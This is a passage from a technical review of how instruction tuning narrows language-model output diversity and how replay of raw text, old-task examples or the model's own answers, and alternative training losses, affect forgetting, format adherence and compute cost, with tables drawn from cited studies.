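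Results across model sizes also suggest that less forgetting is not enough to keep outputs varied. The *Mapping* paper found that larger models tend to forget less. But Springer and colleagues found that larger tuned models in the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families generally wrote less varied stories, even though larger base models wrote more varied ones. The trend was less steady in the models they trained themselves, where ordinary tuning reduced entropy by 1.38, 1.83 and 1.68 at 0.6, 1 and 2.5 billion parameters.

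Knowledge tests can also miss large differences in output variety. Klypa and Cherednichenko tuned Mistral-12B on the same data with two different losses. MMLU accuracy was 58.3% with one and 57.8% with the other, but Self-BLEU on short prompts was 44.5 and 21.2, respectively.

Assistant-format replay covers the context in which people use the model, but if the model has already been through instruction tuning, its own answers are narrow, and replaying them keeps them narrow. A base model's answers under a chat template are varied, partly because many of them are poor or off topic. Springer and colleagues make the related point that penalties on changes in a model's predictions apply both to changes a developer wants and to changes the developer wants to avoid.

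### The template's own effect

Yun, An and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Format*, tested how much the chat template narrows models' outputs. They gave five instruction-tuned models the same nine tasks with and without the template, keeping the weights fixed. The tasks included answering questions, finishing stories, inventing news items and recommending books. Outputs were more varied without the template in 41 of 45 comparisons. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on one set of short stories, removing the template doubled the average distance between output embeddings from 0.19 to 0.38.

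The special markers were only part of the cause. When Yun and colleagues replaced them with meaningless substitutes, or with the plain words "user" and "assistant", answers were still less varied than with the bare instruction. They also found consistently lower token entropy with the template over the first 50 tokens of the answers to 128 instructions. The template evidently narrows the model's choice of openings, which limits what can follow.

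Some of the extra variety comes with lower quality. When Yun and colleagues tuned a model with the template and then prompted it without the template, its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 39% to 24%. A separate scoring model also gave higher scores to answers written with the template. When the researchers left the template out of both tuning and prompting, the answers were more varied on eight of the nine tasks and GSM8K accuracy was 44%. Much of the drop in quality therefore seems to come from tuning with the template and then prompting without it. But an assistant needs some way to tell the user's turns from its own, so a developer can't always drop the template.

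The template doesn't account for all of the narrowing. In experiments by Peeperkorn and colleagues, tuned models given an ordinary text-completion prompt wrote less varied stories than the base models, and the chat template usually reduced the variety further. Karouzos and colleagues tested another part of the format by making the Think models answer without their usual written reasoning. Accuracy fell on many tasks, but variety didn't recover. They conclude that the narrowing is in the weights. Their test kept the chat template, so it doesn't rule out a separate effect from the template.

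### A direct test of raw text

Yun and colleagues also tried something close to raw-text replay, which they call Mixed Training. They tuned Llama-3.2-3B for three passes on Tulu 3's instruction mixture, with and without added samples that resembled pretraining text and had no prompt formatting. When included, these samples made up a third of the training data. The table gives diversity scores for both models. It also gives scores for the model tuned without raw text when it received the bare instruction. The first six rows are average distances between embeddings, and the last three are entropies of the topics, places or titles in 1,024 answers.

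| Task | Template, no raw text | Template, one-third raw text | No template, no raw text |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonGen (sentences from given words) | 0.372 | 0.397 | 0.447 |
| ELI5 (long explanations) | 0.462 | 0.464 | 0.524 |
| Natural Questions | 0.499 | 0.507 | 0.667 |
| WritingPrompts (stories) | 0.425 | 0.434 | 0.551 |
| ROCStories (short stories) | 0.365 | 0.385 | 0.474 |
| Story Cloze (story endings) | 0.377 | 0.407 | 0.456 |
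| News topics | 1.57 | 1.99 | 2.36 |
| Travel destinations | 4.21 | 4.39 | 3.54 |
| Book titles | 4.41 | 3.86 | 3.66 |

Raw text raised diversity on eight of the nine tasks, but mostly by very little. Across the six tasks measured with embeddings, the average rose from 0.417 to 0.432, or about 4%. Dropping the template raised it to 0.520, so raw text produced about 15% of that gain. Entropy rose by 27% for news topics, the clearest improvement, but fell by 12% for book titles. Yun and colleagues describe the improvement as marginal and suggest that limited exposure to unformatted text can't offset the behavior that the template triggers.

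The same models provide a rough test of whether less forgetting brings more variety. On WSC273, which tests whether a model can identify what a pronoun refers to, the base model scored 81.7%. The tuned model scored 74.0% without raw text and 80.6% with it. Adding raw text therefore prevented most of the drop on WSC273, but it prevented only about a quarter of the drop on WebQuestions (a test of factual knowledge) and less than a tenth on MMLU. It made the drop on HumanEval larger. Retention and variety had no simple relationship, and even the strong recovery on WSC273 came with only a small gain in variety.

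Yun and colleagues tested only one model and one share of raw text, and they don't estimate how much the scores would vary between training runs, so differences such as 0.462 against 0.464 may well be noise. They don't specify where the unformatted samples came from or whether the one-third counts examples or tokens. They also give no diversity scores for the base model, so the results don't show what fraction of the original narrowing the raw text prevented.

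No published experiment seems to vary the replay share and measure diversity at each value, though such a result could easily be in the appendix of a paper about something else. Without one, nobody can say whether 5% replay would preserve diversity as well as a third, or whether the 60% that Kalra and colleagues favour for retention would preserve much more. Code Llama's hundred-attempt scores can't settle this, because there was no comparable model trained without replay.

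### Changing the loss instead

Researchers have tested changes to the training loss more thoroughly than replay as a way to keep outputs varied. In 2024, Li and colleagues proposed GEM (game-theoretic entropy maximisation), which makes the pressure towards the correct token fade earlier. Klypa and Cherednichenko show that GEM has the same gradient as ordinary training on a sharpened copy of the model's probabilities, made by raising each probability to the power 1/β, with β below 1, and rescaling the results to sum to 1.

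If a model gives the correct token a probability of 0.9 and one other token 0.1, ordinary training pushes up the correct token's score in proportion to the remaining 0.1. With β = 0.8, the sharpened probability is 0.94, so the push is proportional to 0.06. Training therefore pushes the model less strongly to remove the last of its probability from other tokens.

GEM doesn't restore the base distribution by itself. For example, if the tuning data contained one answer 93% of the time and seven others 1% each, training to the lowest possible loss using GEM with β = 0.8 would give the common answer a probability of about 84% and the others about 2.2% each. That is 1.07 bits of entropy, compared with 0.56 from ordinary training and 3 in the original model. Sampling the ordinarily trained model at a temperature of 1.25 (a setting that flattens its probabilities) would have the same effect. Klypa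 and Cherednichenko point out that real tuning runs stop well before this point, so GEM ends with different weights and may keep more of what the model learned in pretraining.

Their own loss, TOFU (Tempered Focal), combines GEM with a method aimed at the neglect of rare patterns. Focal loss, which comes from computer vision, multiplies each token's gradient by

g(p) = (1 − p)^γ − γ · p · (1 − p)^(γ−1) · ln p,

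where p is the model's probability for the correct token. With γ = 3, the setting they chose, a token with p = 0.1 has a weight of about 1.29, and one with p = 0.9 has a weight of about 0.004. Training thus concentrates on tokens the model doesn't yet expect. TOFU applies this weight to GEM's gradient.

The table gives averages for the three models that had only been pretrained before they were tuned on Alpaca. Klypa and Cherednichenko ran GEM themselves. They don't report how many distinct answers the base models produced.

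| Training loss | Self-BLEU, story endings | Self-BLEU, short prompts | Quality on short prompts (0–5) | Distinct answers out of 10, NoveltyBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 11.0 | 11.7 | 3.4 | – |
| Ordinary | 23.6 | 41.8 | 4.1 | 6.9 |
| Focal | 15.8 | 26.8 | 4.0 | 7.9 |
| GEM | 13.5 | 24.1 | 3.9 | 8.3 |
| TOFU | 11.8 | 19.5 | 3.9 | 8.4 |

On story endings, TOFU brought Self-BLEU almost back to the base models' level. On short prompts, it reversed about three quarters of the rise in Self-BLEU. The ranking was the same for most models on UltraFeedback, a second tuning set, but TOFU's lead over GEM was small on NoveltyBench. High diversity isn't always useful. A fourth loss, λ-PR, gave more varied answers than the base models, but the quality of its answers fell to about 2 out of 5 on short prompts.

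In one example from the paper, Mistral-12B was asked ten times for a funny joke. After ordinary tuning, seven of its answers repeated the same two jokes. After tuning with TOFU, the jokes were far more varied, but several made no sense.

TOFU also helped in mathematics, where variety gives a model more chances to find a correct solution. In all nine comparisons, the TOFU model solved more problems at least once in 16 attempts than the ordinarily trained model did, though its average success rate was usually lower. However, the researchers sampled the ordinary model at a temperature of 1.0 and the TOFU model at 0.3, so these differences may not come from training alone.

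Klypa and Cherednichenko take the success of focal loss and GEM as support for their two proposed causes, but the support is indirect. Focal loss almost stops training on tokens the model already predicts well, so it also keeps the model from becoming overconfident, as GEM does. Its success therefore doesn't show that neglect of rare patterns was the problem. The main comparisons also don't test ordinarily trained models at a higher sampling temperature, which might have produced some of the same variety. When Springer and colleagues raised the temperature of ordinarily tuned models, quality fell and diversity soon stopped rising, so temperature is unlikely to be a complete substitute.

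Unlike raw-text replay, another remedy uses the base model's predictions directly in the user's context. Peeperkorn and colleagues ran the base and tuned models side by side, considered only tokens to which the tuned model assigned high probability, and gave the two models' log-probabilities equal weight. This made stories written for the same prompt more varied for four of the five models and kept their quality, but the gains were modest and every answer required running both models.

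GEM and TOFU need no old data, and no second model when the tuned model is used. They also act on the responses in the tuning set, under the same template that users will see, so they address narrowing more directly than raw text does. The evidence for them covers six general models and two tuning sets, while the evidence for raw text covers one model and one mixture. But Klypa and Cherednichenko trained only small sets of added weights in their main experiments, which may itself limit forgetting, and they didn't compare these losses with replay. A developer could use both, since GEM and TOFU change the loss and replay changes the data, but there seems to be no published test of the combination.

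## Replay across a sequence of instruction-tuning tasks

Developers usually tune a model more than once. They may teach it to write code, then to answer medical questions, then to handle a new language. Each round usually starts from the latest version of the model, because retraining on everything would cost too much. In this process, called continual instruction tuning, each new round can damage the model's performance on earlier tasks as well as the general abilities it had before the first round. Most research on continual instruction tuning replays examples from the earlier tasks, which raises the question of whether this also protects the general abilities.

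### Measuring performance over a sequence

Researchers test the model on its tasks after every stage. Write a(j, i) for the score on task i after training on task j, and T for the number of tasks. Two averages summarise the results:

Average accuracy = (1/T) · Σ a(T, i), summed over all T tasks

Backward transfer = (1/(T − 1)) · Σ [a(T, i) − a(i, i)], summed over all tasks except the last

Average accuracy describes the final model. Backward transfer compares the final score on each earlier task with the score immediately after the model learned it, so a negative value means forgetting. (The *Mapping* paper uses the same term for answers that change from wrong to right.) Suppose a model learns to summarise, then to translate, then to do arithmetic, with these scores:

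| | Summaries | Translation | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| After stage 1 | 80 | – | – |
| After stage 2 | 70 | 60 | – |
| After stage 3 | 65 | 55 | 75 |

The average accuracy is (65 + 55 + 75) / 3 = 65. The backward transfer is [(65 − 80) + (55 − 60)] / 2 = −10.

Backward transfer can mislead when used alone. A model that only ever reached 65 on summaries and 55 on translation would have the same final scores but a backward transfer of zero, because it learned less to begin with and lost none of it. Neither average covers abilities outside the sequence, which need separate tests.

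### Rehearsing 1% of earlier tasks

In *Fine-tuned Language Models are Continual Learners*, Scialom, Chakrabarty and Muresan (2022) first trained T0, a model already tuned on 50 datasets written as instructions, on one new task at a time while rehearsing 0%, 0.25% or 1% of the old training examples. They then tested it on 12 datasets it had never been trained on. Performance on these datasets collapsed without rehearsal, was almost stable with 0.25%, and did not change with 1%. The amount of rehearsal made no visible difference to performance on the new task.

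They then trained T0 on eight writing tasks in succession, including simplifying text, composing haiku and imitating the style of well-known Twitter users. At each stage they rehearsed 1% of every earlier dataset. As a reference, they tuned a separate copy of the model on each new task alone. At the end of the sequence, the 11-billion-parameter model kept 99.8% of the reference performance and the 3-billion-parameter model kept 98.0%. Accuracy on the 12 unrehearsed datasets fell only from 65.6% to 64.4% in the larger model and from 48.2% to 46.6% in the smaller one.

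This result is often the basis for saying that 1% is enough, but the 1% is a share of each old dataset, not of the training mixture. Scialom and colleagues counted 100,000 examples per dataset, so 1% of 50 datasets comes to 50,000 examples. A new task had at most 100,000 examples of its own. Replay therefore made up at least a third of the examples in each stage, and even 0.25% would have come to about 11%. In general, if a developer replays a fraction r of each of k earlier tasks of equal size, the replay fraction by examples is

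k·r / (1 + k·r)

With seven earlier tasks and r = 1%, replayed data makes up only 6.5% of the training mixture. The percentages in this literature therefore can't be compared directly with Bethune and colleagues' 1%, which is a share of the mixture.

Replaying stored examples also worked better than replaying generated ones. Scialom and colleagues tested LAMOL, a method in which the model invents examples of its earlier tasks for replay. The 3-billion-parameter model scored 33.6% on the unrehearsed datasets with LAMOL, compared with 46.6% with stored examples. The researchers suspect that LAMOL suits classification better than writing tasks.

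### Two benchmarks from 2023

Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2023) built *CITB*, a benchmark that measures three kinds of retention separately. They tuned T5-small, a very small pretrained model, on 100 tasks with written instructions, then taught it a sequence of either 19 dialogue tasks or 38 more varied ones. After each stage they tested it on the sequence so far, on the 100 initial tasks and on 119 tasks that never appeared in training. Replay used 10 or 50 stored examples per task, from both the initial tasks and the sequence. Scores from 0 to 100 measure overlap with reference answers.

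| Sequence and training | Tasks in the sequence | Backward transfer | 100 initial tasks | 119 unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 tasks, before the sequence | 22.5 | – | 43.5 | 36.5 |
| 19 tasks, no replay | 35.7 | −4.6 | 38.6 | 32.3 |
| 19 tasks, 10 examples per task | 38.4 | −1.3 | 42.7 | 32.4 |
| 19 tasks, 50 examples per task | 40.4 | +1.6 | 47.1 | 31.8 |
| 38 tasks, before the sequence | 30.5 | – | 43.5 | 36.5 |
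| 38 tasks, no replay | 34.8 | −2.8 | 40.8 | 35.9 |
| 38 tasks, 10 examples per task | 43.1 | −3.6 | 44.0 | 30.1 |

Replay preserved performance on the rehearsed tasks but did not help with unseen ones. In the longer sequence, it lowered the score on unseen tasks to 30.1, compared with 35.9 without replay. A model trained on all the tasks at once also scored lower on them, at 33.9, so only part of the decline is specific to replay.

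The likely reason is repetition. Each new task in the longer sequence had 100 training examples, while the store held 1,000 from the initial tasks alone, so replayed examples made up more than 90% of the data in every stage. The model trained on the same 1,000 examples in all 38 stages and may have learned them at the expense of following instructions in general. Zhang and colleagues similarly attribute the rise to 47.1 on the initial tasks to repeated training on those 5,000 stored examples. T0 was much larger and rehearsed 1,000 examples per dataset, which may be why it kept the abilities it did not rehearse.

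The longer sequence also shows the weakness of backward transfer as a metric. Backward transfer was worse with replay than without, even though the final scores on the sequence were 8.3 points higher with replay. The model had initially reached higher scores on the tasks with replay, so its scores had further to fall.

Even without replay, the model forgot less than Zhang and colleagues expected, which they attribute to the detailed instructions. When they replaced the instructions with a short task label, the average on the longer sequence fell from 34.8 to 13.9, and backward transfer fell from −2.8 to −30.3. Detailed instructions presumably help the model tell tasks apart and apply what it has learned from similar ones.

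In *TRACE*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) designed a harder sequence for chat models. Its eight tasks range from classifying statements about monetary policy to completing Python code and simplifying German news, with 5,000 training examples each. The benchmark also measures changes in general ability, instruction following and safety. Training on these tasks could severely reduce other abilities. The 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 went from solving 28.8% of the school-level math problems in GSM8K to 2%. Its multilingual ability held up better, and the 7-billion version improved on a test of questions in 11 languages.

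Across five chat models, full fine-tuning without replay gave average scores between 43.4 and 51.7 on the eight tasks, with backward transfer between −5.9 and −15.4. With replay, the averages rose to between 51.7 and 56.9, and backward transfer was slightly positive in every model. (*TRACE* divides backward transfer by T, the number of tasks, instead of T − 1, which makes its values an eighth smaller than usual.) The replay data combined 10% of the earlier tasks' data with examples from LIMA, a small general instruction set. The LIMA examples were presumably included for the model's general behaviour and the old examples to protect performance on the old tasks, but Wang and colleagues tested the two only together, so the effect of each can't be separated.

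### Replaying the model's own answers to old tasks

In these experiments, a stored example paired an old prompt with the reference answer from its dataset. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning*, kept the prompts and replaced the answers with the model's own. As with self-generated data in a single tuning run, training on these answers should keep the model close to its earlier state. Their method works as follows:

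1. When a stage ends, the current model answers the training prompts of every earlier task once.
2. A program scores the answers. One version uses the task's own test measure, such as whether the answer is correct. The other uses the model's confidence, the average log-probability of the tokens it wrote, and needs no reference answers.
3. The program keeps the highest-scoring answers, dividing the budget equally among the earlier tasks. With a budget of 1% of 5,000, it keeps 50 answers in total, or about seven per task by the final stage.
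4. The developer adds these to the next task's examples and trains on everything with hard targets.

The researchers tested this on *TRACE*'s eight tasks with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct. They compared it with training without replay, ordinary replay of reference answers, and self-distillation. Self-distillation replays nothing and adds a soft-target penalty for moving away from a teacher copy of the model. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The last two columns are recalculated from the paper's individual task scores because several of its published averages do not match them.

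| Training | Average, as published | Backward transfer, as published | Average, recalculated | Backward transfer, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No replay | 55.02 | −13.93 | 57.68 | −11.31 |
| Ordinary replay, 1% | 62.57 | −4.27 | 65.52 | −3.73 |
| Self-distillation | 61.23 | −1.00 | 61.21 | −1.00 |
| On-Policy Replay, 1%, scored by task | 65.45 | −2.29 | 66.10 | −2.97 |
| On-Policy Replay, 1%, scored by confidence | 65.11 | −2.08 | 65.11 | −2.08 |

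Chen, Zhu and colleagues report that task-scored On-Policy Replay reduced forgetting by 46% compared with ordinary replay. Recalculated from the individual scores, the reduction is about 20%, and the gain in average score is 0.6 points instead of 2.9. The confidence-scored version did reduce forgetting by 44% compared with ordinary replay, but its final average was slightly lower. For Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, the task-scored version's advantage over ordinary replay is also smaller when recalculated, at 0.9 points compared with 3.6 in the published averages.

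Qwen3-8B adds little independent support. Its eight scores for the confidence version are each exactly 2.58 points above those of Qwen2.5, and six of its eight scores for ordinary replay are exactly 0.40 points above, a pattern that separate measurements would be very unlikely to produce. The two methods may also have replayed different amounts of data. As described, ordinary replay takes 1% of each earlier task, which would come to 350 examples by the last stage, compared with 50 for On-Policy Replay. If so, On-Policy Replay achieved its result with much less data, which would count in its favour.

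Whatever the exact figures, ordinary replay accounted for most of the reduction in forgetting. At 1% it removed roughly two thirds of the forgetting. At 10% its published average was slightly higher than On-Policy Replay's (66.08 against 65.92), though its backward transfer was still worse (−1.37 against −0.65).

Self-distillation had the best backward transfer in the table because, as in the invented example, the model learned so little that it had little to forget. On MeetingBank, a task of summarising council meetings, it scored 26.6 immediately after training on the task and 27.8 at the end of the sequence, compared with 69.0 and 59.7 with ordinary replay. The self-distillation penalty had kept the model from learning the task.

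With a 10% budget, Chen, Zhu and colleagues also tried replaying the model's lowest-scoring answers instead of its highest-scoring ones. Backward transfer fell from −0.65 to −3.47, worse than with ordinary replay. Evidently the answers had to be good as well as come from the model itself. Shi and colleagues, however, replayed every answer unchecked and still preserved general abilities well. The two results are compatible, because selecting the worst answers is much harsher than not selecting at all, and because many *TRACE* tasks have one right answer that a wrong example directly contradicts.

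### Learning a replay schedule on a small model

A fixed replay share gives every earlier task the same weight throughout training. Thede and colleagues adjusted replay with a rule based on how much the loss on each sequence had changed. Shihab, Afrin and Sharma (2026), in *Dynamic Proxy-Mixing*, instead used a small neural network, the controller, that learns which task to replay and when. They trained it on small language models and then used it unchanged on large ones.

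Every 50 training steps, the controller receives the current loss on each task so far and the recent change in that loss. Large models have lower losses than small ones, so the program first subtracts each task's running average from its loss and divides by the running standard deviation. A rise from 2.00 to 2.10 in a small model whose loss typically varies by 0.05 and a rise from 1.20 to 1.24 in a large model whose loss varies by 0.02 then both count as two standard deviations.

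The controller gives each task a number a_i, and the share of the next training examples that comes from task i is

w_i = exp(a_i) / Σ exp(a_r), summed over the tasks so far.

If the current task has a value of 2 and two earlier tasks have 1 and 0, their shares are about 67%, 24% and 9%. The controller learns these values by reinforcement learning over 200 complete passes of the small model through a sequence of tasks. Its reward rises when loss falls on the current task and drops when loss rises on earlier ones. In sequences that include safety training, the reward also depends on whether the model still refuses harmful requests without refusing harmless ones.

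The method assumes that small and large models forget the same tasks. Shihab and colleagues compared pairs of models by ranking tasks according to how much each model forgot them, and the rankings correlated at 0.81 to 0.90. The assumption is plausible, but part of the agreement may come from the order of training, since any model has more time to forget an early task than a late one.

They then took a controller trained on a 410-million-parameter model and tested it on Llama-3-8B, using five sequences of three to five tasks each. New-task accuracy is the average score on each task immediately after the model learns it. Final forgetting is the average drop from each earlier task's best score.

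| Replay of earlier tasks | Average accuracy | New-task accuracy | Final forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.9 | 72.4 | 32.6 |
| Fixed 10% | 57.6 | 69.8 | 20.0 |
| Fixed 30% | 60.1 | 67.0 | 15.9 |
| InsCL (chosen by similarity of instructions) | 63.5 | 68.5 | 12.1 |
| Controller trained on the small model | 66.9 | 70.4 | 8.6 |
| Controller trained on Llama-3-8B itself | 68.1 | 70.6 | 7.1 |

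The transferred controller performed nearly as well as one trained on the large model and took about a fiftieth of the computation. The timing of replay seems to matter as well as the amount, since replacing the changing shares with their average over the whole run lowered accuracy to 63.2% and raised forgetting to 12.9 points. The same controller also raised average accuracy over random replay by 7.8 points in Pythia-6.9B and by 8.3 in Mistral-7B, so the transfer was not limited to one model family.

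The transfer was less reliable for medicine and law, because the small models had learned too little about these subjects for their losses to be informative. In the sequence that included both subjects, average accuracy was 63.4% and forgetting was 10.4 points. Shihab and colleagues recommend checking whether the two models forget in similar ways before relying on a controller.

The size of the advantage over other methods is less certain than it appears in the table, because some rows do not fit the paper's definitions. Under those definitions, the gap between new-task accuracy and average accuracy in a sequence of three to five tasks must be between two thirds and four fifths of the size of backward transfer. InsCL's backward transfer is −8.8, which implies a gap of at least 5.9 points, but the table shows 5.0. The rows for fixed 30% replay and for the controller trained on Llama-3-8B have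 the same problem.

Li, Vaccarella and colleagues (2026) also found replay useful in a much smaller study, *Continual Instruction Tuning for LLM-based Management of Continuum Resources*. They tuned a 2-billion-parameter model in eight stages to turn written instructions into settings for a computing platform, and measured how much of the benefit of good settings the model lost on earlier stages. When each stage brought a new kind of instruction, storing 50 examples per stage cut this loss from about 25% to 3%. When the same instructions returned but prices and capacities had changed, it cut the loss from about 70% to 6% or 7%. Each stage drew on only 36 training contexts, so 50 stored examples may have been nearly all the data, and the study doesn't show how little replay would be enough.

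### Old tasks and general text

Replaying stored examples of a summarising task keeps the model's predictions steady on summarising prompts. Replaying raw or general text is meant to preserve what the base model learned in pretraining. People who favour one or the other often want to preserve different things, so a result about old tasks doesn't show what a developer should replay to keep general knowledge.

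The results differ on whether replay also protects tasks that were not replayed. T0 kept its accuracy on 12 datasets outside the replay set, which suggests that replaying a broad set of old instructions protects instruction following in general. T5-small got worse at unseen tasks while replaying a few examples repeatedly, so replay does not always protect them. In both cases the unseen tasks were also written as instructions. They test whether a model can follow new instructions, but they are poor evidence of whether it remembers rare facts or can continue an ordinary document.

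Replaying general text does not reliably keep a model from forgetting a task either. Feng and colleagues found that replayed web text helped small models keep a newly learned skill but did little to help larger ones keep it. They did not test replay of the old task in the same sequence.

Chen, Geng and colleagues made the closest direct comparison, in two-stage experiments on memorised facts. Replaying some of the original facts worked better than using unrelated text when the second stage taught a skill, but not always when it taught more facts. The result may not carry over to instruction tasks, since the old material was a list of facts. *GeRe* (2025), a method from Chen, Zhu and colleagues, replays general samples across a sequence of tasks to preserve abilities from pretraining.

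A fair test would train each model on the same long task sequence with the same number of replayed tokens, drawn from old tasks, general text or both. It would then measure performance on old tasks, unseen instructions and general knowledge separately. *TRACE* includes most of these measurements, but its replay condition combines old tasks with general instructions and contains no raw text.

Developers can also preserve a general behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests, by storing examples of it and replaying them as they would for an earlier task. Shihab and colleagues did this in a sequence that began with safety training and continued with code, creative writing and mathematics. The final model refused 58.7% of harmful requests with fixed 10% replay and 81.2% with the learned schedule, under which it still answered 88.3% of harmless requests. The controller replayed more safety examples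 during the writing stage, when refusals began to weaken. This method protects only behaviour that developers have thought to store and measure, whereas replaying general text may also protect abilities that nobody has listed.

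## What replay costs in format adherence and compute

Replaying raw pretraining text could make a model worse at answering in the required format, because the text lacks the structure that instruction tuning teaches. Replay also requires more computation unless it replaces some of the instruction data.

### How raw text could weaken the format

A base model continues a prompt until it produces an end-of-sequence token or reaches the length limit, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. Instruction tuning teaches the model to recognise the chat template, answer in the form the user asked for, and end its turn with a marker. Replaying raw text could interfere with this in four ways.

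Ordinary documents contain no turn markers, so the model has to learn them from other data. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two models whose embeddings for these markers were still random when mid-training began. The smaller model still trained successfully, but the larger one became unstable. Its developers fixed this by setting each marker's embedding to the average of its word pieces' embeddings, then training only the input and output layers for 100 steps. The case shows that pretraining on raw text can leave a model unprepared for the chat template, though it did not involve replay.

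Documents also continue past the point where an answer would stop, so a model that treated a question as the start of a document might answer "The Loire, at about 1,000 kilometres" and then describe the river's source and tributaries. The training loss gives some reason to expect this to be rare. Training on each token of raw text lowers the scores of all other tokens in proportion to their current probabilities. If the model can distinguish documents from conversations, it already gives the end-of-turn marker a probability near zero in documents, so training barely lowers the marker's score. Interference should be greater when the replayed text resembles a conversation but doesn't follow the template, though this is a plausible prediction rather than a measured effect.

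Raw text carries loss on every token, so it can supply a large share of the training signal. A related experiment suggests that predicting more than the answer isn't harmful in itself. Iyer and colleagues placed worked examples in some of OPT-30B's training prompts. The average five-shot score was 51.6 with loss on the final answer only, and 54.8 when the loss also covered the first example's answer and everything after it. A model trained without worked examples scored 56.0. But the extra tokens were instruction data, so the experiment doesn't show what loss on web pages does.

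If the number of updates is fixed, replaying raw text also leaves fewer updates for instruction data. The effect of this reduction on format adherence is hard to separate from the effect of the raw text itself.

### What OPT-IML measured

Iyer and colleagues scored most of their validation tasks with Rouge-L, which compares a written answer with a reference. If the longest series of words that appears in both, in the same order, has L words, the score is

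2L / (words in the answer + words in the reference).

Rouge-L gives a correct answer a lower score if it is in the wrong form. If the reference is "Loire", the answer "Loire" scores 1, while "The river is the Loire" scores 2 × 1 / (5 + 1), or 0.33. For four tasks, the researchers instead measured accuracy, counting the listed option to which the model assigned the highest probability as its answer.

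As Iyer and colleagues raised the share of raw text, Rouge-L scores improved and accuracy fell. If raw text had made the model ramble or ignore the required form, the opposite would be more likely, because run-on answers lower Rouge-L and choosing among listed options requires no writing. They attribute the result partly to a change in the balance between generation and classification tasks in the rest of the training data. If they are right, a developer could avoid some of the lost accuracy by holding that balance fixed when adding raw text. Accuracy was also measured on few tasks, so it is less stable than Rouge-L.

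A separate experiment using dialogue instead of web text did find a problem with format. Iyer and colleagues took about 320,000 conversations from the data used for BlenderBot 3, a Meta chatbot. They separated the turns with line breaks and trained the model to predict each whole conversation. These conversations made up 0.5% of the training data.

| Task category | Zero-shot, without and with dialogue | Five-shot, without and with dialogue |
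|---|---|---|
| Word analogy | 17.2 → 10.4 | 57.8 → 57.5 |
| Stereotype detection | 58.9 → 51.9 | 82.3 → 83.4 |
| Toxic language detection | 60.0 → 61.9 | 70.0 → 65.4 |
| Average of all categories | 46.0 → 44.8 | 57.6 → 57.5 |

The researchers read the model's answers and found that it had become worse at producing the single words or short, specially formatted phrases that the word-analogy and stereotype tasks required. They stress that the lower stereotype score doesn't mean the model was more biased. With five worked examples in the prompt, the losses on these two tasks nearly disappeared, so the model could still produce the right format when it was shown examples. On toxic language, however, the five-shot score fell, and the researchers found a similar problem with tasks that required unusual decision words instead of "yes" or "no".

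The size of the effect is uncertain because scores also varied in another experiment, where the researchers changed only the cap on how many examples large datasets could contribute. Across nine settings of the cap, zero-shot scores ranged from 8.8 to 17.2 on word analogy and from 47.9 to 60.2 on stereotype detection. Both scores with dialogue fall within those ranges, and the comparison model had the highest word-analogy score of the nine. The inspection of the answers is therefore better evidence of a format problem than the drops in score.

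OPT-IML's prompts also had no chat markers. They separated the instruction from the answer with ordinary text such as "Answer:" or "Output:", which made instructions and conversations easier to confuse than a modern template would. Iyer and colleagues left dialogue out of their final models but kept 5% raw text.

### Format in newer experiments

Shi and colleagues measured format adherence in more detail, but they started with models that could already follow instructions. Training on new data consisting of short factual answers damaged that ability. The table shows how often the models satisfied different kinds of IFEval constraint, averaged over the six combinations of model and subject. The models' own answers had a chat template, unlike the start-token text.

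| Constraint | Before training | No replay | Start-token text | Models' own answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 59.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% | 61.5% |
| Layout, such as lists or JSON | 89.8% | 35.2% | 83.3% | 90.7% |
| Required opening or ending | 89.7% | 12.8% | 55.1% | 88.5% |
| Required content, such as a postscript | 100.0% | 23.6% | 83.3% | 94.4% |
| Combinations, such as giving two answers | 72.9% | 10.4% | 50.0% | 60.4% |

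Although answers became much shorter without replay, the models did much worse on structure and content than on length limits. For example, SmolLM3 replied to a request for a letter in lowercase with one sentence that began with a capital. With start-token text, answers recovered to 62% of their original length, and the models still followed most of the layout constraints. They did much worse on required openings and endings, perhaps because these depend on where a turn begins and ends, which text without a template doesn't show. That category had only 13 instructions per model, so its percentages are rough.

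The retrained models failed more often when their answers changed in length, but length alone doesn't explain these results. Among IFEval prompts that the original models had answered correctly, the retrained models failed 20% of the time when their answers were within about 25% of the original length, 70% when they were less than a quarter as long, and 49% when they were more than 25% longer. Replaying the instruction dataset's own answers kept solutions to math problems at their original length, but accuracy still fell by 4.3 points.

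Format problems can also make a model look less capable than it is. On BIG-Bench Hard, the scoring program couldn't extract an answer from 96 of the original models' 1,620 responses, compared with 721 without replay and 72 with InstructReplay. The original models answered 1,154 correctly, compared with 571 without replay and 1,143 with InstructReplay.

*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) reports a similar effect in a larger model, Qwen3-32B. The researchers trained it on 9,963 examples of a desired trait, none written by Qwen, and mixed in 2,956 of Qwen's own responses to unrelated prompts. With this replay, the share of responses that the scoring program could read rose from about 71% to 96%, and accuracy on GPQA, the graduate-level science test, rose from 50.5% to 65.2%. If unreadable answers counted as wrong, accuracy among the readable ones was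 about 71% without replay and 68% with it, so the whole gain could have come from better formatting.

In both studies, replay improved format adherence because the new data had weakened it. But a base model learning the format for the first time gets it mainly from the instruction data, and raw text takes up part of the training. Neither study replayed real web pages, and each used only one replay share, so they don't show how adherence changes as a developer adds more raw text.

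### The cost in training steps

A replay fraction of ρ multiplies the number of steps by 1/(1 − ρ) if the amount of target data is fixed, and displaces target data if the total amount of data is fixed. The table applies both rules to a run of 4,000 steps. Its last column uses the rate from Iyer and colleagues, who tuned their 30-billion-parameter model for 4,000 steps on 64 GPUs in 19 hours, or 1,216 GPU-hours.

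| Replay fraction | Steps relative to no replay | Steps needed for 4,000 target steps | Target steps if the total is 4,000 | Extra GPU-hours with target data fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | 4,040 | 3,960 | 12 |
| 5% | 1.05 | 4,211 | 3,800 | 64 |
| 10% | 1.11 | 4,444 | 3,600 | 135 |
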